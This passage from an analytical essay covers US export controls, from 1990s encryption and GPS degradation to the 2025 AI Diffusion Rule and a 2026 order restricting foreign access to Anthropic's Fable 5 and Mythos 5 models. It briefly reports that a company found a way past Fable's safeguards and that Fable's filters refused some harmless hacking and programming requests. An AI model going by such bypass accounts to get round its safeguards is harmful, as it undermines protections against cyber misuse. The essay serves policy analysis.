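In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) acknowledged that people increasingly used encryption to protect their privacy and that the market for it mattered to the American economy. But the controls still applied to all destinations. Under the new rules, exporters of products with keys longer than 40 bits generally had to commit to *key recovery*, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key, according to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*.

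The government later stopped requiring key recovery for 56-bit products, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. By then 56-bit keys were no longer safe. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had broken one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

The decisive change came on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* allowed companies to export encryption products with any key length to businesses and individuals, usually after a technical review. Companies could also export retail products to foreign governments. Seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained excluded. Programmers could publish open source encryption code on the internet if they notified the US government.

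Allied governments did not get easier access to more specialised products until October, when the Department of Commerce (2000) stopped distinguishing between government and private buyers in the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. It explained that the EU had just eased exports among 23 countries and that American companies should not be at a disadvantage.

American users could get Netscape's 128-bit encryption by the summer of 1995, so the export lag for most foreign users was at least four and a half years. Commercial competition was probably the main reason the lag ended, since officials repeatedly mentioned that competition. The court cases may also have helped. While Bernstein was still waiting for his rehearing, the January rule freed the kind of code he wanted to publish, which spared the government the risk of a lasting defeat in court.

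### FREAK and Logjam

American and foreign browsers had to connect to the same websites, so server software supported both strong and export-grade encryption. The browser and server selected which to use at the start of each connection. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the export-grade options, but many servers still offered them in 2015.

In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, whose discovery Censys' *The FREAK Attack* credits to Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wireless connection, could alter a browser's opening message to make it request export-grade encryption. The server then sent a 512-bit key for setting up the connection, the longest that 1990s rules had allowed in easily exportable products. (Keys of this type must be much longer than the message keys in the table to give the same protection.)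 Several widely used browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not requested it.

By 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers made one such key when they started up and kept reusing it, so breaking it could expose many connections. According to *Attack of the week* (Green, 2015), the vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the American tax authority and the NSA, as well as the page where the FBI collected tips from the public. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) found that the flaw, known as FREAK, affected an outside server that an Australian state used in its online election. Researchers had made the flaw public less than two weeks before voting began.

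Two months later, researchers announced a related flaw called Logjam, which *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes. It affected another way of agreeing on a key, in which many servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number. An attacker could do most of the calculation for that number once, in advance, and then break individual connections quickly. The researchers could downgrade connections to 80 percent of the servers that still supported this kind of export-grade encryption by attacking the most common prime.

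Neither FREAK nor Logjam would have worked without the weak options that companies had added to comply with US export rules, but those rules were not the only cause. FREAK also needed a programming mistake in the browser, Logjam exploited a weakness in the protocol, and administrators had had 15 years to switch off the old options. There is little public evidence that criminals used either flaw. Internet software has to work with everyone else's, so weakening the foreign version can also weaken the American one, which was not the case with fighter aircraft. Some weak options may have remained in use after 2015, and *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of websites, still checked for them.

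### GPS and the deliberate error

The US military built GPS for its own use but left one signal open to everyone. A receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts those times to distances, and calculates its position from them. From 1990 the military added a constantly changing error, called *Selective Availability*, to the open signal, mainly by varying the timing of the satellites' clocks. The signals travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 100 billionths of a second makes a satellite seem 30 metres nearer or farther than it is.

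With the error switched on, civilian receivers were accurate to within about 100 metres. American and approved allied forces had receivers with secret codes that removed the error, and their official accuracy was about 22 metres. Allied forces were treated much better over GPS than allied governments were over encryption, but allied civilians got the same poor signal as everyone else, including American civilians.

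During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, the Pentagon turned off the error in the civilian GPS signal for everyone, because it had too few military receivers and many soldiers carried civilian ones.

Civilians also learned to remove the error themselves, through *differential correction*. Engineers set up a station with a receiver at a precisely known position. If a satellite is 20,200,000 metres away but its signal indicates 20,200,060 metres, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres for that satellite, which suitably equipped receivers nearby can apply. This cut their error to a few metres, because the deliberate error was nearly the same for all receivers in an area. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard broadcast such corrections free of charge to help ships navigate, even though another part of the US government was adding the error.

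In 1996 Clinton said he intended to end Selective Availability within ten years. He switched it off on the night of 1 May 2000 and told civilian users they could locate positions "up to 10 times more accurately" than before (Clinton, 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) put the new accuracy at 12 metres or better more than 95 percent of the time.

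By then the military needed the error less because it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it everywhere. Differential correction had probably removed most of the error's remaining military value, since any enemy with a competent engineer could set up a correction station. A good deal of money was also at stake. A White House fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), counted more than 4 million users and projected that the market would double within three years, to over $16 billion.

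GPS is more like hosted access to an AI model than like exported software. The United States could improve the signal worldwide overnight, but nobody could recall the 40-bit encryption programs already on people's computers. The government could also have degraded the signal again just as quickly, and StrategyPage expected it to do so in a war, at least in the affected areas. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, and its page *Selective Availability* states that it has no intention of ever doing so again.

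### Galileo

A better signal did not reassure European governments, because Washington still controlled it. In February 1999, while the deliberate error was still in the signal, the European Commission's *Galileo* proposed a European satellite navigation system. It warned of "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" if Europe did not control the systems on which its safety depended. The next month, a Commission official, Luc Tytgat, told an American audience that GPS was "a military solution and system" and would not give Europe the service it needed, according to Nextgov's *EU to launch homegrown satellite navigation system* (1999).

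The American government opposed Galileo. In 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers demanding that they abandon the project, according to a student thesis by Guney. *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure*, in Times Higher Education, reports that the European Commission answered American objections by saying that a military system always carried a risk of civilians "being cut off". The Commission also accused the United States of preaching free competition while trying to avoid it. European ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002, almost two years after the deliberate error in civilian GPS had ended.

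Many Americans did not believe the Europeans' explanation. CSIS put the likelihood of the United States shutting off GPS for Europe at "nil" and wrote that Americans suspected a commercial motive, or a wish to gain some control over American military activity. The commercial suspicion had some basis, because the Commission itself had written about jobs and industry. But the European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason. The Americans were considering only how likely a shut-off was, and even a very unlikely one could be too dangerous to leave to another government once aircraft and emergency services depended on the signal.

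Selective Availability probably helped the case for Galileo, because it was a daily reminder that another country set the quality of Europe's signal. It can't have been the main reason, since Europe went ahead with Galileo after the United States turned Selective Availability off. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, nearly 18 years after the Commission's proposal, and Europe relied mainly on GPS in the meantime.

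## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the sorting of countries by access to chips

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three groups by how much AI technology they could have. American encryption rules in the 1990s had treated nearly all foreigners alike, including allies. The new rule limited the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy and introduced the first American export control on the weights of AI models. Its text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

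### Three groups of countries

Developers train and run frontier models on large clusters of specialised chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States had required a licence to sell the best chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries since 2022, and to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia since 2023. The 2025 rule extended this requirement to most of the world but exempted 18 close allies.

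| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No limit | No licence for companies based in this group |
| Middle group | Most other countries, about 120 | Limits for each country and company | No licence if a company based in the United States or a close ally holds them securely |
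| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial | No exports |

The rule limited how many chips a middle-group country such as Poland could buy, though its companies could buy the same chips as American ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts the limit to 49,901 H100s, then the standard Nvidia chip for AI, for each middle-group country until the end of 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its limit and refuse them after that. A government could double the limit by signing an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year needed no licence and did not count towards the limit. A middle-group company that met strict security standards could also apply for a separate allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

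The rule used 10^26 training operations as its measure of a frontier model. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a fair assumption for a well-run cluster, a country that put its whole allocation into one data centre could train such a model in about two months. A company with only the 1,700 licence-free chips would need more than four and a half years. According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier. The country limit alone would not have guaranteed that, but it left little room for several large projects at once.

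American cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere if they met the conditions in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). For example, a company with 100,000 controlled chips had to keep at least 50,000 in the United States and at least 75,000 in the United States and the allied group combined. It could put no more than 7,000 in any one middle-group country.

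### The first control on model weights

The rule controlled the weights of *closed-weight* models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. An Israeli or Polish company would have needed a licence to hold such a model on its own computers, but not to use it through the provider's hosted service.

The rule also covered models that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology. A French developer whose model crossed the threshold could have needed Washington's permission to give a copy to a customer in Poland, a fellow member of the European Union, even though France was in the most favoured group.

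BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model was above the threshold. The second exemption applied the reasoning behind foreign availability, which is that controlling an item does little good if foreign buyers can get a comparable one elsewhere.

### The allies in the middle group

The middle group included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, and 17 of the EU's 27 members. Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore were also in it. BIS's announcement did not explain why each country was placed in that group. CSIS suggested that Washington had also unofficially screened for partners whose own export controls were strict enough to stop chips from reaching China.

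On the day the rule was announced, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the limits on some EU countries, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. India and Israel also complained, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted because they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

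Central Europeans also complained that the rule would restrict the movement of chips within the EU, where goods normally move freely. A German company would have needed American authorisation to send a large shipment of chips from Munich to a data centre in Warsaw. This would have given investors a clear reason to prefer Munich to Warsaw, even if they never expected to reach Poland's limit.

In the rule's defence, most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, so most countries would probably not have been constrained by the limit for a while. That is a reasonable defence of the limit's size, but it doesn't explain why Poland needed a limit. Carnegie, which accepted the rule's basic structure, thought that Poland, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland posed little risk of smuggling or misuse, and wanted the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland in the top group. It also pointed out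 that the rule didn't state how a country could move to a higher group.

### What the rule was for

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI spread. Officials expected that better models would help malicious users make chemical or biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. They also wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. Carnegie describes the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over undecided countries, which would get more chips if they accepted American security standards.

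Some countries would have gained from the compromise. Companies in the Gulf had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023, and under the new rule they could have bought small quantities without one.

The most common criticism was that customers denied US chips would turn to China. Seven Republican senators made this argument to the commerce secretary in April 2025, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. CSIS replied that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, was at least one or two generations behind in performance and could not replace Nvidia in the short term. It worried instead that, over time, countries in the middle group might cooperate on a modest set of AI technology that did not depend on Washington, as European governments had done with the Galileo satellite navigation system, and rely more on open-weight models, which the rule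 did not restrict.

Defenders also said that few of these countries had been serious contenders to build frontier models. CSIS answered that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it was never going to win. That seems right about how governments react, and Malaysia, India and the Emirates had already planned large investments. CSIS was less convincing when it argued that the limit would shrink from about 50,000 H100s to some 13,000 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, because those 13,000 chips would do the same amount of computing. The limit would tighten only relative to American companies, which faced no limit at home and would keep adding chips.

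Carnegie, by contrast, thought the licence-free allowance of 1,700 H100s was too generous, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and collect that many through each. It proposed lowering the allowance to about 300.

Malaysia shows how hard the rule's aims were to reconcile. CSIS expected it to suffer most, since it was on course to have the third-largest data centre capacity in the world by 2026. Oracle, an American cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have broken the 7 percent limit. But much of the business at risk was leasing to Chinese companies, which the rule was meant to stop. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027.

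### Repealed or only unenforced

Accounts differ on whether the Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025 or just stopped enforcing it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) helps explain why. It announced "a rescission" but added that BIS still planned to publish a regulation to formalise it. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and that instruction took effect at once. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), by the law firm Akin, more accurately says that the department had "initiated" a rescission.

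BIS did not publish the formal repeal until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For 18 months, the rule had remained in the regulations, but BIS did not enforce it. Allies could buy chips without being restricted by the rule, but they had only the administration's promise that this would continue.

The long gap also left companies unsure which of the older restrictions restated in the 2025 rule still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence under a 2023 rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

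The two main reasons the department gave for dropping the rule were that it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The excluded allies had evidently influenced the department, although American chip and cloud companies had been lobbying for the same result.

### Gulf agreements and an export programme

The administration promised a replacement but at first relied on deals with individual governments. On 15 May 2025, when companies would have had to start complying with the old rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, most of them for American companies operating there.

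Deliveries were slower than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, under security and reporting conditions. CSIS equates 35,000 GB300s to about 132,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the 2025 rule's limit for a whole country. But that rule would also have let an approved company have about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026, so the Gulf companies did not clearly get more than they could have had under it. They got their authorisations through negotiation, which Poland and Portugal did not need because they faced no limit.

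Carnegie had warned that the US government did not have enough staff to negotiate dozens of such agreements, and that its officials might give away an important technology for minor trade concessions.

For everyone else, the administration created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The order required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government would support the packages it chose with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Companies must still obtain any required export licences, so the programme promotes sales without giving foreign governments a right to buy. Like Trump's arms transfer order of February 2026, it is meant to strengthen American industry and influence through exports.

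BIS also drafted a new licensing system that would have sorted shipments by their computing power. It withdrew the draft in 2026, and an official said it had never gone beyond an early stage, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy towards China by considering some sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, the law firm Baker McKenzie reported. The change covered the H200, an improved version of the chip that CSIS had used to count Poland's allocation.

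### The November 2026 rule

The regulation that formally ended the Diffusion Rule also closed a gap in the older controls. BIS had said in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a Malaysian data centre. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a company based in China, or in another arms-embargoed country, with computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

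The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the government believes these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore is a close military partner.

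In an article for investors, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) called the new rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That is a fair description for Poland and Portugal, which no longer face the threat of a limit, but a Malaysian data centre company now needs a licence it did not need before. American companies operating in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, so Malaysia can still host large numbers of chips more easily if Americans own them. General Rice had offered Japan a similar arrangement, with American F-22s on Okinawa.

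The United States thus still sorts countries, but more narrowly, by where officials think chips are being diverted to China. In May 2025, Carnegie predicted controls on Southeast Asia and warned that smugglers would respond by moving to countries without them, perhaps India or countries in Latin America. If they do, BIS will have to keep adding countries, and may end up with something close to the middle group it has just abolished.

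### Computing power as a measure of capability

The November rule also removed the control on model weights, which the government had never enforced. Jenner & Block note that the control's threshold of 10^26 operations was only a proxy for what a model could do. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, or an equally capable one with fewer. The developer of a strong model just below the threshold could have sent the weights to a company in Poland, or even in China, without needing a licence under that control.

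The control mainly targeted future models. CSIS put models such as GPT-4 at around 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. According to Carnegie, the rule was based on the idea that greater scale in computing power, data and use would probably bring major breakthroughs over the next decade. If so, the strongest models would eventually have exceeded the threshold.

BIS could have lowered the threshold, which it had said would apply "initially". But a lower threshold would also have covered many older and weaker models, unless they qualified for the exemption for models less capable than the best open-weight model. Better training methods would have weakened the limits on chips too, because a middle-group country could have used them to train stronger models with the same 50,000 chips.

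## The order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models

The Diffusion Rule did not limit hosted access, so people in Warsaw or London could use the same American models as people in Chicago. In April 2026 Anthropic itself restricted a model with unusual hacking ability to organisations it had chosen. Two months later the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's next two models.

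### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

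Such a model can be used both to repair software and to break into it. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could fix flaws before anyone exploited them. Anthropic named eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

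Foreigners still benefited indirectly, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, users abroad get the repair too. But a French bank could not use the model to check its own systems. In mid-June no European bank had access to it, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

Britain was better placed than most allies because of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. EU institutions had to ask for access, which Anthropic offered in early June after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*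 (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. Many of them worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had limited time to prepare. Foreign organisations in this second group joined about eight weeks after the first American ones, and the delay was Anthropic's decision.

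### Three days of public access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its strong safeguards blocked many requests related to hacking, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 resembled the weaker export version of a weapon, except that Americans without special approval had to use it too.

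At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic would need a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the country, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*.

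The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, such as a Canadian in Boston, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Foreign partners that already had Mythos Preview presumably kept it.

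### Britain's request and the G7 talks

The British government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the world's most advanced AI had been cut off for everyone in Britain, "not by us, but by a decision taken in another country" (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*).

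An American official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a member of the G7 group of large democracies, would be "completely illogical" (reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026). The official said the United States was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere. If Fable's safeguards were faulty, a British user could misuse the model as easily as a German one, but so could an American, and the order did not bar Americans.

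The most likely reason for this inconsistency is that Commerce used the law it had. Export controls restrict foreigners, so a department using them to stop a product quickly has to start with foreigners. A member of the House of Lords similarly defended the Americans, saying that they had used the legislation available and had no hidden agenda.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It would have let selected countries or companies use the strongest American models despite the ban, and the diplomats who described it to Reuters had not settled which. President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von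 der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models, partly because their financial systems were connected.

The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* said that Washington had not committed to a trusted partner scheme. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported at the time that American officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for the whole world than for one country.

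### Americans first, then everyone

On 26 June, Lutnick's department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Chatham House noted that all the approved organisations were American. In the same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request.

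Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, including for its international partners.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public worldwide | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
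| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | Public worldwide | US organisations, with many foreign partners still waiting |

### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that the dispute began when another company told the government it had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic later identified the company as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic responded.

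David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that the finding could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An official told Axios that the government had also tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

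Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. Anthropic did not mention a request to fix or withdraw Fable in either of its two statements. More than 80 security specialists, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to drop the controls because they made it harder to find and repair flaws.

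Anthropic's best argument is the comparison with Kimi, which concerns foreign availability. If anyone could get the same help from a Chinese model, the order did not keep it from foreigners. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself. An official who had just learned of one way past the safeguards could also reasonably fear that someone would find a worse one, although Anthropic said nobody had yet found a method that unlocked a wide range of harmful uses.

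Anthropic also trained an additional safeguard, which suggests there was something to fix. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also makes the model refuse harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. So I think the flaw was real but too small to justify withdrawing the model from everyone within hours.

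Hostility between the government and Anthropic probably made the response harsher. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given an American company, and Anthropic was fighting it in court. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. But its request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were also worried about such models in general. Anthropic engineers were also reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries, so part of the government valued the model highly.

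Semafor reported that the White House restricted Mythos because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access, according to Feedbagel's summary, *Trump administration blocks allies from accessing Anthropic's advanced AI model Mythos*. Sacks gave a different reason in public. If the report is right, the order was partly meant to stop an adversary, and allies lost access because the order did not distinguish them from China.

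### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department sent the letter privately, so outsiders had to infer its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the department was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations, the rules for dual-use goods. He said this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and that such controls could apply to the model's weights, its outputs or any use of it.

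The weights fit export law best, since someone can copy them and take them abroad. But a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary foreign users, who never receive them, though it would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, because letting them work with the weights could count as a deemed export. Rozenshtein points out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

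Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said the Biden administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technologies from the deemed export rule because of the effect on American businesses (Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*).

Some of a model's outputs could also count as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model gave a foreigner instructions for building such software, the answer might need a licence. But most people ask for help with emails, spreadsheets or ordinary programs, and export law doesn't obviously cover those answers.

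The order's coverage of all access was its most far-reaching part and had the weakest legal basis, given Commerce's own earlier opinions on remote use of software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein says the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to hosted software. The vote doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the power, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. But the bill had not become law when Commerce sent its letter.

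Commerce could still have defended a ban on all access as a precaution, by arguing that the safeguards were unreliable and any foreign user might get an answer that needed a licence. But if the safeguards worked nearly all the time, it would be hard to justify stopping a Canadian student from using Fable for an essay. The legality of the order therefore depended partly on how well the safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

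Export specialists told Reuters that the order's legal basis was shaky, according to The Next Web. McGuire thought there were probably ways to regulate remote access, but said it was hard to judge without seeing the letter. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the order ended with its legal basis still unsettled, much as the encryption rules changed in 2000 before Daniel Bernstein got his rehearing. A developer that receives a similar letter will again have to choose between obeying it and risking penalties to test it in court.

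### How far the order was a refusal to allies

The refusal lasted 18 days, which is very short compared with earlier ones. Britain waited twelve years for American nuclear information after the McMahon Act, and Japan never got the F-22. The order was aimed at foreigners, but in practice Americans lost and regained access to Fable 5 on the same dates as everyone else, including allies.

Allies did wait longer for Mythos 5. The decision of 26 June is better evidence of a preference for Americans than the original order, because by then Commerce was choosing individual organisations and could have included a British bank or a Canadian power company. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That was more than two months after the first American institutions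 got the model back. The government may not have been responsible for all of the delay, because Anthropic also had to agree to give the agency access, and their talks took months.

The shutdown of Fable in the United States probably helped to end the order quickly. American businesses had lost the model too, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick solution because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. The next order might not cut off Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check their users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). If developers can separate Americans from foreigners, a future government could cut off allies while its own citizens kept working, and it would face much less pressure at home to lift the order.

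Allied governments seem to have had little influence on when the order ended. Anthropic trained the new safeguard and promised American officials earlier access to its models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no comparable commitments to Britain or the EU in its announcement. In the last week of June, while still cut off from both models, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains and critical minerals (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)).

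Turkey lost access to the F-35 because it bought a Russian air defence system despite American warnings, but Britain and Canada had done nothing to provoke the June order. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," said Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who argued that it would be a mistake to keep relying too heavily on certain models (Fortune (2026)). An ally can try to meet conditions on its own conduct, but it can do little about a dispute between the US government and an American company.

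Axios reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again when it sees fit. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to create a licensing process with clear standards. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such a law might protect allies from sudden decisions, but it could also make a nationality test permanent.

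Schneider, who interviewed McGuire, pointed out that a government knows a fighter jet's range, speed and weapons years before it decides who may buy it. But even a careful review of an AI model before release can miss weaknesses that users later find, so officials will want to be able to stop access after release as well. McGuire thought developers could make this risk very low through research and close cooperation with the government, since models had already become harder to misuse over the previous year or two.

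Singapore's government told parliament in July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier AI "for the foreseeable future" (MDDI (2026)).

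## Staged releases and the dispute over British testing

Foreign customers can also get a model later than some Americans when no export control covers it, if the developer releases it in stages and includes only Americans in the early ones. In June 2026 the US government began to influence who got new models first. By late September it had asked two companies to withhold new models from Britain's official testers.

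### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about hacking. It directs agencies to build classified tests, which the head of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

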